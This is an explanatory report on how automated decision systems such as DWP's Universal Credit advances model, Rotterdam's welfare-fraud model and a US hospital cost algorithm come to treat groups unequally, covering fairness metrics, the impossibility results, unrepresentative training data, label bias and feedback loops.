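# Opaque AI systems, unrepresentative training data and biased automated decisions

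## How decision systems learn from records, and what counts as bias

A decision system is software that scores, ranks or classifies people and either makes decisions about them or advises an official who does. Welfare offices, banks, employers, police forces and hospitals use such systems to choose whom to investigate, lend to, interview, search or treat. Many of these systems learn rules from records of past cases. Critics worry that the records often describe a different mix of people from the one the system will assess, so that it misjudges some groups. They also worry that the misjudgment goes unnoticed because outsiders cannot see how the system reaches its outputs. This section defines the terms needed to test both concerns, mostly using the example of a fraud model in daily use at a British ministry.

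### One applicant, one score

Suppose a woman in Leeds loses her job and claims Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people with little or no income. She cannot wait for the first payment, so she asks for an advance on it. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which made 1.4 million such advances in 2024–25, runs a model on her request before paying her. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP's official transparency record of the system, outlines how the model uses characteristics of the claim to estimate the probability that the request is fraudulent.

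A *model* here is a formula whose numbers a computer has tuned. Its *inputs* are the claim characteristics. The computer tunes the numbers using *training data*, in this case past requests for advances. Each request has a *label*, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. (The barristers' magazine *Counsel* describes the training data as DWP's records of past fraudulent claims.) In a typical training run, the computer compares the formula's outputs with the labels, adjusts the numbers to reduce the mismatch, and repeats. DWP then applies the finished formula to its *target population*, the new applicants, whose outcomes nobody knows yet.

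The resulting probability is the woman's *score*. It has no effect until someone sets a *threshold*, the score above which a member of staff reviews a request. With a threshold of 0.60 (an invented figure), her request would go through at a score of 0.58 and be sent for review at 0.61. Lowering the threshold catches more fraud but also delays more honest people.

A label is a record, and it can be wrong. When DWP works out how often its model is right, it counts a flag as correct if the official who reviewed the request refused to pay. If officials are too suspicious of some kinds of applicant, their refusals still count as successes in the accuracy figures.

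DWP says the model advises staff and makes no automated decisions. The member of staff who reviews the woman's request sees no risk rating and isn't told that a model sent it. The requests for review also include control cases that the model did not rate as risky. But requests that no fraud control flags are approved automatically, typically on the same day, while a request that the model flags and an official then approves typically takes one day longer. So the model does determine who gets checked, without a human. The CJEU's *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023) announced a ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union on a similar question, involving the German credit agency SCHUFA. The court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender who receives it relies heavily on it.

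### Counting the errors

A yes/no prediction about the woman can turn out in four ways. If the model flags her and the request is fraudulent, that is a true positive (TP); if it flags her and she is honest, a false positive (FP). If it lets a fraudulent request through, that is a false negative (FN), and if it lets an honest one through, a true negative (TN). The share of a group for whom the predicted outcome is true, here the share of fraudulent requests, is the group's *base rate*. Three measures do most of the work in arguments about bias:

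- Selection rate = (TP + FP) / everyone. Of all the people scored, how many does the system flag?
- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN). Of the people it should not flag, how many does it flag?
- False discovery rate = FP / (FP + TP). Of the people it flags, how many should it have left alone?

The false positive rate and the false discovery rate have the same numerator, and even good reference works confuse them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* defines the false positive rate as wrong flags divided by all flags, which is the false discovery rate. The two rates can differ widely. An agency can compute its false discovery rate from the cases it reviewed, but the false positive rate also requires some knowledge of the people it did not review. DWP gets some of this knowledge by sending a random sample of low-risk requests to its staff.

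A hypothetical system screens two groups of 1,000 people. Group A contains 300 true cases and group B contains 100. In both groups, the system correctly flags 80% of the true cases and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 300 | 100 |
| True positives | 240 | 80 |
| False negatives | 60 | 20 |
| False positives | 70 | 90 |
| True negatives | 630 | 810 |
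| People flagged | 310 | 170 |
| Selection rate | 31% | 17% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| False discovery rate | 22.6% | 52.9% |

An honest person in either group has a one-in-ten chance of being flagged. Yet more than three-quarters of the flags in group A are correct, compared with fewer than half in group B. This gap arises without any malfunction, because group B has more honest people to flag by mistake and fewer true cases to find.

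To lower group B's false discovery rate to 22.6% while still catching 80 true cases, the operator would have to cut wrong flags there from 90 to about 23. Group B's false positive rate would then fall to 2.6%, and an honest member of group A would be nearly four times as likely to be flagged as an honest member of group B. Equalizing selection rates would not solve the problem either. If the system flags 310 people in group B, at most 100 of them can be true cases, so at least 210 flags are wrong, a false discovery rate of 68% or more.

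### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that this is a matter of arithmetic. Write *p* for a group's base rate, FPR for its false positive rate, FDR for its false discovery rate, and FNR for its false negative rate, the share of true cases that the system misses. The ratio of wrong flags to right ones is FDR / (1 − FDR). It is also FPR × (1 − *p*) divided by (1 − FNR) × *p*, since wrong flags come out of the honest part of the group and right flags out of the rest. Setting the two expressions equal gives

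FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × FDR / (1 − FDR) × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same false discovery rate and the same false negative rate, only *p* can differ on the right side of the equation, so different base rates produce different false positive rates. In the example, *p* / (1 − *p*) is 3/7 for group A and 1/9 for group B, which makes group A's false positive rate nearly four times group B's, as in the attempted repair.

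In the same year, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. Both papers took up the dispute over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The result concerns three conditions. The first is that a score be calibrated within each group, meaning that among people with a score of 30%, about 30% turn out to be true cases whichever group they belong to. The second is that true cases have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who are not true cases also have the same average score in both groups. No method can meet all three conditions unless it predicts perfectly or the base rates are equal.

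Averages are enough to show why. In a calibrated system, a group's average score equals its base rate *p*. Suppose the true cases have the same average score *x* in both groups, and everyone else has the same average score *y*. Then *p* = *px* + (1 − *p*)*y*, which rearranges to *p* / (1 − *p*) = *y* / (1 − *x*). The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be too. The only exception is *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, where every true case scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. Kleinberg and his co-authors point out that a panel of human officials who put a number on each applicant faces the same limit. Settling for near-equality doesn't help much, because any scoring method that comes close to meeting all three conditions must come close to perfect prediction or to equal base rates.

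Accuracy still matters because it helps determine the total inequality between groups. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, studied scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole. They showed that the gap between groups in calibration and the gaps in average score, suitably weighted, add up to the model's mean squared error multiplied by the difference between one group's share of the true cases and its share of everyone else.

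The invented example satisfies the identity. Group A accounts for 75% of the true cases and about 44% of the others. If each flagged person gets a score of 2/3 and each unflagged person 1/19, the actual proportions of true cases among them, the mean squared error is 0.091 and the total is 0.029. The entire total comes from calibration, because the error rates are equal. Shifting some of it into the error rates without improving the predictions leaves the total unchanged, and using a cruder model increases it. However, the gaps can be positive or negative, so a disadvantage in one place can cancel an advantage in another, and a small total does not prove that each gap is small.

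Adding criteria to a checklist does not resolve the conflict. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) traces it to arguments over educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s, and proves more broadly that no finite list of criteria can certify that a system is fair. Each criterion compares some average between the groups, and if the groups' data differ at all, they differ on some average that the list omits. This holds even when base rates are equal. The omitted criterion may be one that nobody has a reason to care about, which makes the theorem less alarming for a regulator. The paper also shows that adding well-chosen criteria shrinks the worst remaining violation.

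All these results treat base rates as given. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) drops that assumption and lets people change their behaviour in response to the rule that will classify them. Equal error rates and equal false discovery rates can then hold at the same time, even between groups in quite different circumstances. The paper proves that such rules exist in a model of behaviour, but this gives little help with an applicant whose circumstances are already fixed when the system scores her.

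DWP's own figures show this conflict. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment of the model that scored the woman in Leeds, compares groups on their selection rates and on the share of flags that officials confirmed, which is 1 minus the false discovery rate. The model flagged non-UK nationals at 2.27 times the rate of UK nationals, and officials confirmed those flags about equally often (0.97 times, a difference that chance could explain). The disparity in false discovery rates is therefore negligible. But fraud is rare in this scheme. DWP puts fraud and error at no more than £60 million out of £0.8 billion. If fraud is rare in both groups, the two ratios imply that an honest non-UK national was roughly twice as likely to be flagged as an honest UK national.

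Other groups in the assessment fare worse. The model flagged applicants aged 55 to 65 at 2.80 times the rate of those aged 35 to 44, and its flags for the older group were correct only 0.58 times as often. DWP took this as a sign that the model was underperforming and committed to retraining it. The model flagged couples at 0.83 times the rate of single claimants, and officials confirmed those flags only 0.24 times as often. DWP rates this outcome "good" because both ratios are below 1, but judged by false discovery rate it is one of the worst results in the assessment.

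### Two senses of "bias"

Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum gave an influential definition of bias in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996). They call a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. Discrimination is unfair if it denies someone a good, or assigns them a bad outcome, on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds. So a systematic error with no unfair outcome is not bias, and neither is a one-off injustice. By their definition, the gap between 22.6% and 52.9% does not count as bias until someone has argued that it is unfair.

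Later usage is looser. *Algorithmic Bias* (Birhane, 2026) uses the term for outcomes that are prejudicial, discriminatory, unjust, inaccurate "or otherwise disparate", which combines moral judgments with purely numerical differences. It is clearer to use *bias* only for a systematic difference in how a system treats groups, and to ask separately whether that difference is unjustified. Anyone with the records can measure the difference, but people who agree on its size may still disagree about whether it is justified.

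Philosophers disagree about how to measure fairness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the maxim of treating like cases alike does not settle the question, because it can mean either that people who behave alike should get like scores or that people with like scores should turn out to behave alike. Brian Hedden holds that calibration within groups is the only statistical measure that fairness requires, since without it the same score is different evidence about different people. Lily Hu replies that a score calibrated for men and women, or for Black and white people, will still be miscalibrated for some other grouping of the same individuals unless it is perfectly accurate. Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King instead use the ratio of false positives to false negatives as a sign of whether the operator cares equally about each group. In the invented example, that ratio is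 1.2 for group A and 4.5 for group B, so a system with identical error rates looks suspect by their test. Ben Green and Lily Hu doubt that a clash between statistics makes fairness impossible. An agency that has to run a system must still choose a measure, as Amsterdam did for its welfare-fraud model.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, gives the example of a bank whose model tends to give women lower scores than men. This puts women at a disadvantage, but it may still be lawful under equality law if using the model is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

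The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which oversees the rights of EU citizens in Britain after Brexit, conducted an inquiry of this sort into reports that DWP's model discriminated by nationality. It closed the matter in August 2026 without further action. According to the IMA's *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), DWP satisfied the IMA, partly with classified material, that nationality is not a risk factor in the model and that effective safeguards are in place. The 2.27 measurement still stands, but it covers all non-UK nationals, while the IMA is responsible only for citizens of the EU and a few neighbouring states.

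The absence of nationality from the inputs also doesn't rule out discrimination by nationality, because other inputs can act as a *proxy*, carrying information about a trait that the system never receives. The ICO gives the example of a model that uses working hours to recommend redundancies. In a trade where more women than men work part-time, the model can discriminate by sex even if its data doesn't record sex.

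## What unrepresentative training data is, and how it differs from wrong labels

DWP's model scores the woman in Leeds with a rule learned from other people's requests, and that rule can be wrong for her for two reasons. The training data is *unrepresentative* if the earlier applicants were a different mix of people from today's, or if their cases entered DWP's files by a different route from hers. The data has *label bias* if officials recorded outcomes wrongly, and did so more often for people like her than for others. People often call both problems "biased data", but they need different fixes. Gathering more records in a better way can fix unrepresentative data but does little for label bias, because the new records contain the same wrong outcomes.

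### Representative of whom, and for what

Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, traced the word "representative" through more than a century of use. They found that it could mean a typical example, a random sample, a miniature of the population, or simply data that supports sound conclusions, and they advise writers never to use it without further detail. A dataset represents a particular population. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, point out that data that represents Boston may not represent Indianapolis, and data from Boston 30 years ago probably doesn't represent Boston today.

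Whether training data is representative depends as much on how the model is used as on the population the data describes. Suppose a city keeps files on everyone it has investigated for welfare fraud. Those files may work well for training a model that helps investigators decide which open case to take up first, since the people in open cases came under suspicion in much the same way. But they are poor training data for a model that ranks every welfare recipient in the city, because most recipients have never been suspected of fraud.

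Training data is unrepresentative when its make-up differs from the target population in a way that matters for the prediction. No sample matches its population in every respect. Chasalow and Levy recall a Jorge Luis Borges story about a congress meant to represent all of humanity, whose founders cannot decide whether one delegate stands for cattlemen, Uruguayans or men with red beards. Which characteristics matter depends on the task. The data for a fraud model needs to reflect the population's ages, for example, if the same bank balance or missed appointment means something different at 22 and at 55. The EU's AI Act likewise ties the representativeness of data to a system's intended purpose.

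Data can also become unrepresentative over time. In the 1880s, American life insurers charged Black customers the standard premium for two-thirds of the standard benefit, citing mortality figures from the 1870 census and other sources. Chasalow and Levy, drawing on the historian Dan Bouk, describe how Black activists and their allies replied that figures from a period so close to slavery could not represent the future of free people. The activists also argued that equal insurance was a matter of right, whatever the figures showed, and this argument does not depend on representativeness. Data can match the population perfectly and still record the effects of injustice, a problem that Suresh and Guttag call historical bias.

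Some researchers use "representative" for data with equal numbers from every group. It is clearer to call such data *balanced*, because having equal numbers from each group can conflict with matching the population. If a population is 90% group A and 10% group B, a proportionate sample of 1,000 people contains 100 from group B. A balanced sample contains 500, which gives a model far more data on group B to learn from, but it can distort the overall base rate. If the outcome being predicted occurs in 10% of group A and 30% of group B, its rate is 12% in the population but 20% in the balanced sample.

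An analyst can correct this by counting each record from group A 1.8 times and each record from group B 0.2 times, which brings the rate back to 12%. Survey statisticians have weighted records this way since the 1930s. They can use an unrepresentative sample as long as they know each person's chance of entering it. Welfare offices, banks and police forces seldom know those chances, because nobody designed their files as samples.

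### Four faults in the records

Suresh and Guttag distinguish seven sources of harm in machine learning, from the state of the world the data describes to how officials use the finished system. One of the seven, representation bias, occurs when the data contains too little information about part of the population. For systems that score people, it helps to separate four faults because they call for different remedies.

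A group may be missing from the training data, or scarce in it, even when the sampling was done correctly. In Suresh and Guttag's example, a medical dataset covers adults aged 18 to 40, of whom perhaps 5% are pregnant. Even a perfect sample would include few pregnant patients, and a model usually makes more errors on groups with few training examples. The obvious remedy is to collect extra records from the scarce group.

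Developers may over-sample the outcome they want to predict. Fraud, for example, is rare, so a random sample of claims contains few cases of it, and developers often add known cases until fraud makes up a large share of the training data. This helps the model find patterns, but it also inflates the scores because fraud is more common in the training data than among actual claims. A formula can correct the scores under a condition discussed below.

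People may have entered the records because someone already suspected them, for example when a neighbour phoned in a tip or an inspector chose their street. The records then reflect the habits of neighbours and inspectors as well as the conduct of the people they watched. Collecting more records in the same way doesn't make the data more representative.

Finally, an agency may know outcomes only for the people it selected. A bank has application forms from everyone who asked for a loan, but it has repayment records only for the people it lent to. It doesn't know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, and collecting more applications wouldn't provide that information. Some agencies fill the gap by assuming an answer, for instance by recording everyone they never investigated as honest, which turns missing outcomes into wrong labels.

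### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

All four faults are relevant to a model that the city of Rotterdam used from 2017 to 2021 to choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The city built it with the consulting firm Accenture, ranked every recipient by risk score, and investigated those with the highest scores, about 1,000 people on average. Some only had to show bank statements or proof of address. Others received home visits in which investigators reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes. According to a Dutch government answer published by the Tweede Kamer (2021), the lower house of parliament, the city's position was that the algorithm estimates a risk of fraud and does not detect fraud.

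The public knows the model's workings because of a long campaign by an investigative newsroom. Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) describes more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries. Of the dozens of cities the reporters contacted, only Rotterdam was willing to share its code. The city also shared the list of inputs and its own evaluations, and it released the model file under threat of court action.

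The city refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and instead sent a web page of histograms showing how each input was distributed. The reporters found the underlying rows of data, without names or postcodes, in the page's source code. Rotterdam said this should not have happened and asked them to delete the rows. The reporters kept the rows for the analysis after consulting privacy experts and media lawyers.

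Lighthouse Reports describes Rotterdam's model as a *gradient boosting machine*, which combines many small decision trees. Each tree assigns a person a value based on the answers to up to nine questions, such as "Is your gender female?" The computer builds the trees in sequence, each one to reduce the errors left by those before it. The model adds up the values from 500 trees and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. It uses 315 inputs, including age, gender, neighbourhood, the length of the person's last relationship and caseworkers' comments on physical appearance. The label records whether a past investigation found a breach of the rules, but doesn't distinguish fraud from an honest mistake.

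The training data did not resemble the city's welfare recipients. People under 27 make up 6.93% of recipients but only 0.4% of the training data. It included 52 of them, while a proportionate dataset of the same size would have included about 880. Yet age was the strongest input, with nearly three times the influence of the next, and younger people got higher scores. When the reporters changed only people's ages, the average score rose from 0.45 to 0.559.

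Weighting the data would not have fixed the model here. Each of the 52 people would have had to stand for 17, so one person's unusual history would have counted 17 times. Fifty-two cases are also too few to show how much of the penalty on youth reflects young people's conduct. A decision tree that splits people at age 35 gives a 22-year-old a value learned almost entirely from people in their late twenties and early thirties.

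The records also contained far too many breaches. About half the people in the training data were labelled as having committed a breach, compared with around 21% in a sample the city had picked at random. This is to be expected, because besides the random sample, the city drew on themed investigations of particular groups, anonymous tips and the model's own selections.

To measure how the model treated different people, the reporters ran the training data through it and counted as flagged anyone whose score would fall in the top 10%. They compared real groups in the data, such as parents and non-parents. They also tested the effect of changing a single trait while keeping everything else fixed. To do this, they made two copies of the whole dataset, changed everyone to a man in one and a woman in the other, and scored both.

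| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Poor Dutch against good Dutch, all else fixed | About 2.2 times as likely to be flagged |
| Dutch requirement not passed against passed about two years ago, all else fixed | More than 1.5 times as likely |
| Women against men | 1.25 times as likely |
| Parents as they stand in the data | Almost 1.7 times their share of the data |
| Everyone given one child, all else fixed | 1.09 times the normal rate of flags |
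| People in financial difficulty as they stand in the data | More than twice as likely as others |

Having a child in itself raised the risk of a flag only slightly. Most of parents' excess risk came from other traits they tend to share, such as having been in a relationship. Women's other traits, by contrast, partly offset the effect of gender. Their average score was 0.01 higher than men's, and the gap grew to almost 0.02 when only gender changed. The gender result is less stable than the rest. In a synthetic dataset built to resemble the real one, men were slightly more likely to be flagged than women when other traits were not held fixed, although being a woman still raised the score when they were.

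Small effects could add up. A profile of a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be flagged as one of a single Dutch man. The language inputs matter most for judging ethnic discrimination, because the model had about 20 of them but no direct measure of ethnicity. Rotterdam later accepted that the language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for a migrant background.

All of these figures are selection rates. The histogram page did not include the labels, so the reporters could not compute a false positive rate or a false discovery rate for any group, or test whether a given score meant the same risk for men and women. They also didn't know which people belonged to the random sample. A fair model would flag more young recipients if they broke the rules more often, but the released data can't show whether they do. Without a count of wrongly suspected people, calling the model discriminatory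 based on these figures relies on a judgment that language, age or gender should not raise suspicion, or should not raise it this much.

The model's poor performance makes the burden harder to defend. By the city's own evaluation, it was only 50% better than picking people at random. The AI ethicist Margaret Mitchell, who reviewed its performance curve for Lighthouse Reports, called it "essentially random guessing". The city's code included a script to check whether the top 10% contained too many people of a given age, gender, district or relationship status, but Rotterdam confirmed that it had not used it. The city suspended the model in 2021, saying that similar internal checks had found bias it could not remove.

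The city's court of audit, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, had examined the city's algorithms that year in *gekleurde technologie*, and the city adopted all of the report's recommendations. A second audit also criticized the city, but much more mildly, according to Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico’s AI*.

### Correcting a score for the wrong base rate

Too many breaches in the training data is the one fault in Rotterdam's file that arithmetic might repair. Call the model's score *s*, the base rate in the training data *p* and the base rate in the target population *q*. The corrected score *s*′ satisfies

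*s*′ / (1 − *s*′) = *s* / (1 − *s*) × [*q* / (1 − *q*)] / [*p* / (1 − *p*)].

The formula comes from Bayes' rule. The odds that a person is a true case equal the odds for the whole population, multiplied by how many times more common that person's characteristics are among true cases than among everyone else. If that multiplier is the same in the training data and in the population, the analyst only has to replace the training data's overall odds with the population's.

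Suppose a model trained on data that is half breaches gives someone a score of 0.70, which is odds of 0.70 / 0.30, or 2.33. The training odds are 0.50 / 0.50, or 1, and the real odds at a 21% base rate are 0.21 / 0.79, or 0.27. The corrected odds are therefore 2.33 × 0.27, or 0.62, which is a probability of about 0.38. A caseworker who took the original score at face value would think the person had probably broken the rules, when they probably had not.

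The correction multiplies everyone's odds by the same number, so it changes the scores but not their order. Rotterdam took its cases from the top of a ranked list, so over-sampling breaches would not by itself have changed who was investigated. In a system with a fixed threshold, such as the invented 0.60 for DWP's model, inflated scores would send more people for review.

The multiplier works only if the rule-breakers and compliant people in the training data each resemble their counterparts in the population. Whether someone broke the rules may affect their chance of being in the training data, but among people with the same outcome, age, language and district must not affect it.

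Rotterdam's data fails this test, as the published figures show. Reducing the share of breaches from 50% to 21% means counting each compliant person 1.58 times (0.79 / 0.50) and each rule-breaker 0.42 times. Even if all 52 people under 27 were compliant, this correction would lift their share of the data only from 0.4% to about 0.65%. Their real share is 6.93%, so something other than the outcome kept young people out of the data.

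Lighthouse Reports gives a hypothetical case of how selecting people by suspicion can skew training data. Tips may uncover more breaches than themed investigations, and if tips mostly concern women, the model will associate women with breaches. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of men and 20% of women break the rules. The city investigates 100 women after tips and finds 60 in breach, then finds 20 in breach among 100 men in a themed investigation. A model trained on these cases that knows only a person's gender will learn to score women at 0.60 and men at 0.20.

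Correcting for the overall base rate, which is 40% in the file and 20% in the city, lowers the women's score to 0.36 and the men's to 0.09. The women's score is now four times the men's, although the two groups behave identically. Applying the formula to each group separately gives the correct score of 0.20 for both. But this requires the true base rate in each group, which the city can learn only by investigating some people at random. And with 315 inputs, many traits besides gender could be tied to how people entered the file.

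### Cost of care as a stand-in for need

A hospital algorithm in the United States has the contrasting fault: its records cover the right people but misstate what happened to them. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied commercial software that picks out patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million Americans a year. The software is meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the label is each patient's total medical cost in the following year.

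The researchers obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, along with their insurance claims, diagnoses and laboratory results. This let them compare each patient's score with the cost of their care and how ill they were. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme. It referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

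The algorithm showed little racial bias when judged by cost, but it was biased when judged by health. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995, and the figures stayed close at higher scores. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a fair cut-off by replacing healthier White patients just above the line with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients being swapped were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

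The gap arose because the health system spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All of them had insurance, but poorer patients find it harder to reach a clinic or take time off work, and Obermeyer and his colleagues also point to evidence of mistrust and of discrimination by doctors. The same spending therefore indicated more illness in a Black patient than in a White one. Excluding race from the software's inputs made no difference to this problem.

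Fairness measures that compare predictions with outcomes, such as calibration, false positive rates and false discovery rates, take the recorded label as the truth, so they don't detect label bias. An auditor who checked the scores in this case against the label would have found them well calibrated for both groups and might have approved the system. The researchers found the bias because they had a second, independent measure of health.

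### Would a perfectly representative sample have helped?

It would not have, and an experiment in the same study comes close to showing this directly. The researchers trained three new models on a random two-thirds of the hospital's patients and tested them on the remaining third. Training data and target population therefore matched, apart from chance. They built all three models in the same way, again without race, and changed only the label. When the label was total cost, 14.1% of the patients in the highest-risk group were Black. When it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up in the year, 26.7% were. (A third model, which predicted the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays, was meant to capture avoidable spending.)

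Changing the label made the model somewhat less accurate at predicting expenditure. The highest-risk 3% of patients under the cost model accounted for 16.5% of all costs, compared with 12.1% under the model of chronic conditions. A hospital might prefer the cost label if its real aim was to limit spending, but it has little reason to if it wants to reach the sickest patients. Doctors' enrollment decisions did not fully correct the racial disparity under the cost label. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores.

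The experiment also suggests a way to tell the two faults apart, which is to ask whether the problem would disappear if the agency had an unlimited random sample of the target population and recorded outcomes exactly as it does now. If it would, the data was unrepresentative. If not, the cause lies in the label, another measurement or the world itself. More cost data would only have given a more precise estimate of the unequal spending.

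Suresh and Guttag illustrate the same point with two invented colleagues. A medical researcher finds that her model misses heart attacks in women, so she adds more records of women who had them, and the model improves. Her co-worker finds that a hiring model rates women as less suitable than men. He adds many more women to the data, but nothing changes because the label is a rating given by people who undervalue women. In their terms, the researcher fixed a problem with how the data samples people, while her co-worker has a problem with how it measures them. Representative sampling doesn't correct mismeasured inputs either. Barbosa da Silva, Birminghamm and colleagues (2026) note in *Bias-Mitigated AI as a Foundation for Resilient and Effective Health Systems* that pulse oximeters overestimate blood oxygen in people with darker skin. A representative sample of patients would contain that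 error in full.

More recent work tries to diagnose the problem before anyone trains a full model. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, took 1,024 records from a health-cost dataset, balanced by race, and estimated how many records a model would need to learn what high-risk patients look like in each group. With total cost as the label, the estimates for Black and White patients differed by a factor of about 1.4, a sign that "high risk" meant different kinds of patients in the two groups. With chronic conditions as the label, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero, so changing the label removed a problem that remained after balancing the data.

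In a set of chest X-rays, by contrast, the same method indicated a need for more images from particular groups, and collecting them reduced the gaps in accuracy by 29% to 96.5%, depending on the finding. The measure detects that a label picks out dissimilar patients in two groups, but someone who knows medicine still has to decide which label better reflects patients' needs.

### How selection feeds back into later records

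A decision system also helps create the records its successor learns from. Rotterdam retrained its model every year, and the people the model had picked went into the next training set. The usual worry is a *feedback loop*, in which an early bias towards one group produces evidence that appears to justify it.

Whether this happens depends on whether the system uses the number of breaches or the rate per check. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 people, 100 of whom break the rules. The city makes 150 checks in the first district and 50 in the second, and finds 15 and 5 breaches respectively. If it divides next year's checks in proportion to the breaches found, it will repeat the same split every year, although the districts are identical. If it sends all 200 checks to the district with the most breaches, the other will produce no new records. But the rate per check is 10% in both districts.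 For a model that learns from the outcome of each investigation, as Rotterdam's did, the larger number of checks in the first district is not in itself evidence of higher risk there.

Such a model can still be wrong if investigators also search one district more thoroughly. Suresh and Guttag describe an employer that measures the quality of factory work by counting workers' errors. A site under stricter monitoring records more errors for the same quality of work, which then encourages even stricter monitoring. In the two districts, suppose that home visits uncover 80% of breaches and document checks 40%. If the first district gets the visits and the second the document checks, the recorded rates are 8% and 4%, although the true rate is 10% in both. This is label bias produced by unequal selection, and it leads the model to rate residents of the first district as twice the risk. The city may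 respond with more home visits there.

Missing outcomes also make errors persist, but less visibly. Suppose a city's fraud model scores one group's risk too high and another's too low. The city investigates many people in the first group, finds few breaches, and can use those results to correct the next model, provided that the investigators judged fairly. It investigates hardly anyone in the second group, so that group's breaches go unrecorded and its scores stay low. In lending, the errors that persist are the ones that harm applicants. A bank that wrongly approves a loan soon learns of the default, but a creditworthy applicant it refuses never gets the chance to show that they would have repaid.

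Without labels, Lighthouse Reports could not measure whether such a loop had developed in Rotterdam. The conditions for one were present, because the city trained the model on cases the model had selected, together with cases from tips and themed investigations. The city also had the main safeguard, the random sample that produced the 21% figure. DWP has a similar safeguard, since it sends some low-risk requests to staff at random. An agency can use these random cases to learn what happens among people the model would not have selected, but only if it keeps the cases identifiable in the file and investigates them in the same way as the rest.

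## Why a model errs more often on groups it has seen little of

Even if an agency draws its training data at random from the target population and its officials record every outcome correctly, the model can still make far more errors on a small group than on everyone else. Training minimizes the average error, and a small group has little effect on an average. A small group also supplies few examples, so what the model learns about that group in particular is unreliable. Collecting more data makes this learning more reliable, but the group may still have just as little effect on the average.

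### One cutoff for two groups

In a hypothetical example, the values of a blood marker are spread evenly from 0 to 20 in each of two groups of people. In group A, which supplies 95% of the records, everyone above 10 has a certain illness. In group B, which supplies the other 5%, everyone above 7 has it. A developer trains a model whose only input is the marker, so it can learn only one cutoff for both groups.

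Place the cutoff at *c*, somewhere between 7 and 10. The model then raises a false alarm for members of A between *c* and 10, who are (10 − *c*) / 20 of their group. It misses ill members of B between 7 and *c*, who are (*c* − 7) / 20 of theirs. The overall error is

0.95 × (10 − *c*) / 20 + 0.05 × (*c* − 7) / 20.

Raising the cutoff by one unit removes 4.75 percentage points of error through A and adds 0.25 points through B, so training raises it all the way to 10.

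| Rule | Errors in A | Errors in B | Errors overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff at 10 | 0% | 15% | 0.75% |
| Cutoff at 8.5 | 7.5% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Cutoff at 7 | 15% | 0% | 14.25% |
| 10 for A, 7 for B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The rule with a cutoff of 10 is 99.25% accurate. It errs only by classifying ill members of B as healthy, and it misses 3 in every 13 of them.

A larger share of the data would not help group B until B became the majority. If B supplies a share *b* of the records, raising the cutoff by one unit changes the overall error by (2*b* − 1) / 20, which is negative whenever *b* is below one half, so the cutoff stays at 10 whether B makes up 5%, 20% or 49% of the data. At exactly half, every cutoff from 7 to 10 is equally good. Above half, the cutoff drops to 7 and the errors fall on group A. Making the sample match the population therefore does not fix the problem, and neither would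 adding a million records in the same proportions.

*Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (2026) describes this effect more generally. When a group is small or has a different base rate, training can shrink the range of inputs that the model counts as positive. Under certain conditions, the true cases this excludes come disproportionately from the disadvantaged group. In the marker example, moving the cutoff from 7 to 10 excludes true cases only from B.

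In this example, reweighting, which Amsterdam tried on its welfare-fraud model, only shifts errors from one group to the other. If the developer counts each record from B more than 19 times, the cutoff falls to 7 and group A has the 15% error rate instead. A developer who minimizes the error rate of whichever group fares worst would choose 8.5, which gives both groups the same error rate but makes ten times as many errors overall as the unweighted model. The developer can fix the problem by adding an input that records the group, or a good proxy for it, so that the model can learn both cutoffs.

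### Few examples, unstable estimates

With that input, a model trained on 1,000 records, 950 from A and 50 from B, places each group's cutoff halfway between the group's highest healthy record and its lowest ill one. With *n* records from a group, the nearest record on either side of the true boundary is about 20/*n* away on average. The midpoint then misses the boundary by about 10/*n*, which misclassifies 1/(2*n*) of the group, or 1% of B and 0.05% of A. B's error rate is far below the earlier 15%, but it is still 19 times A's.

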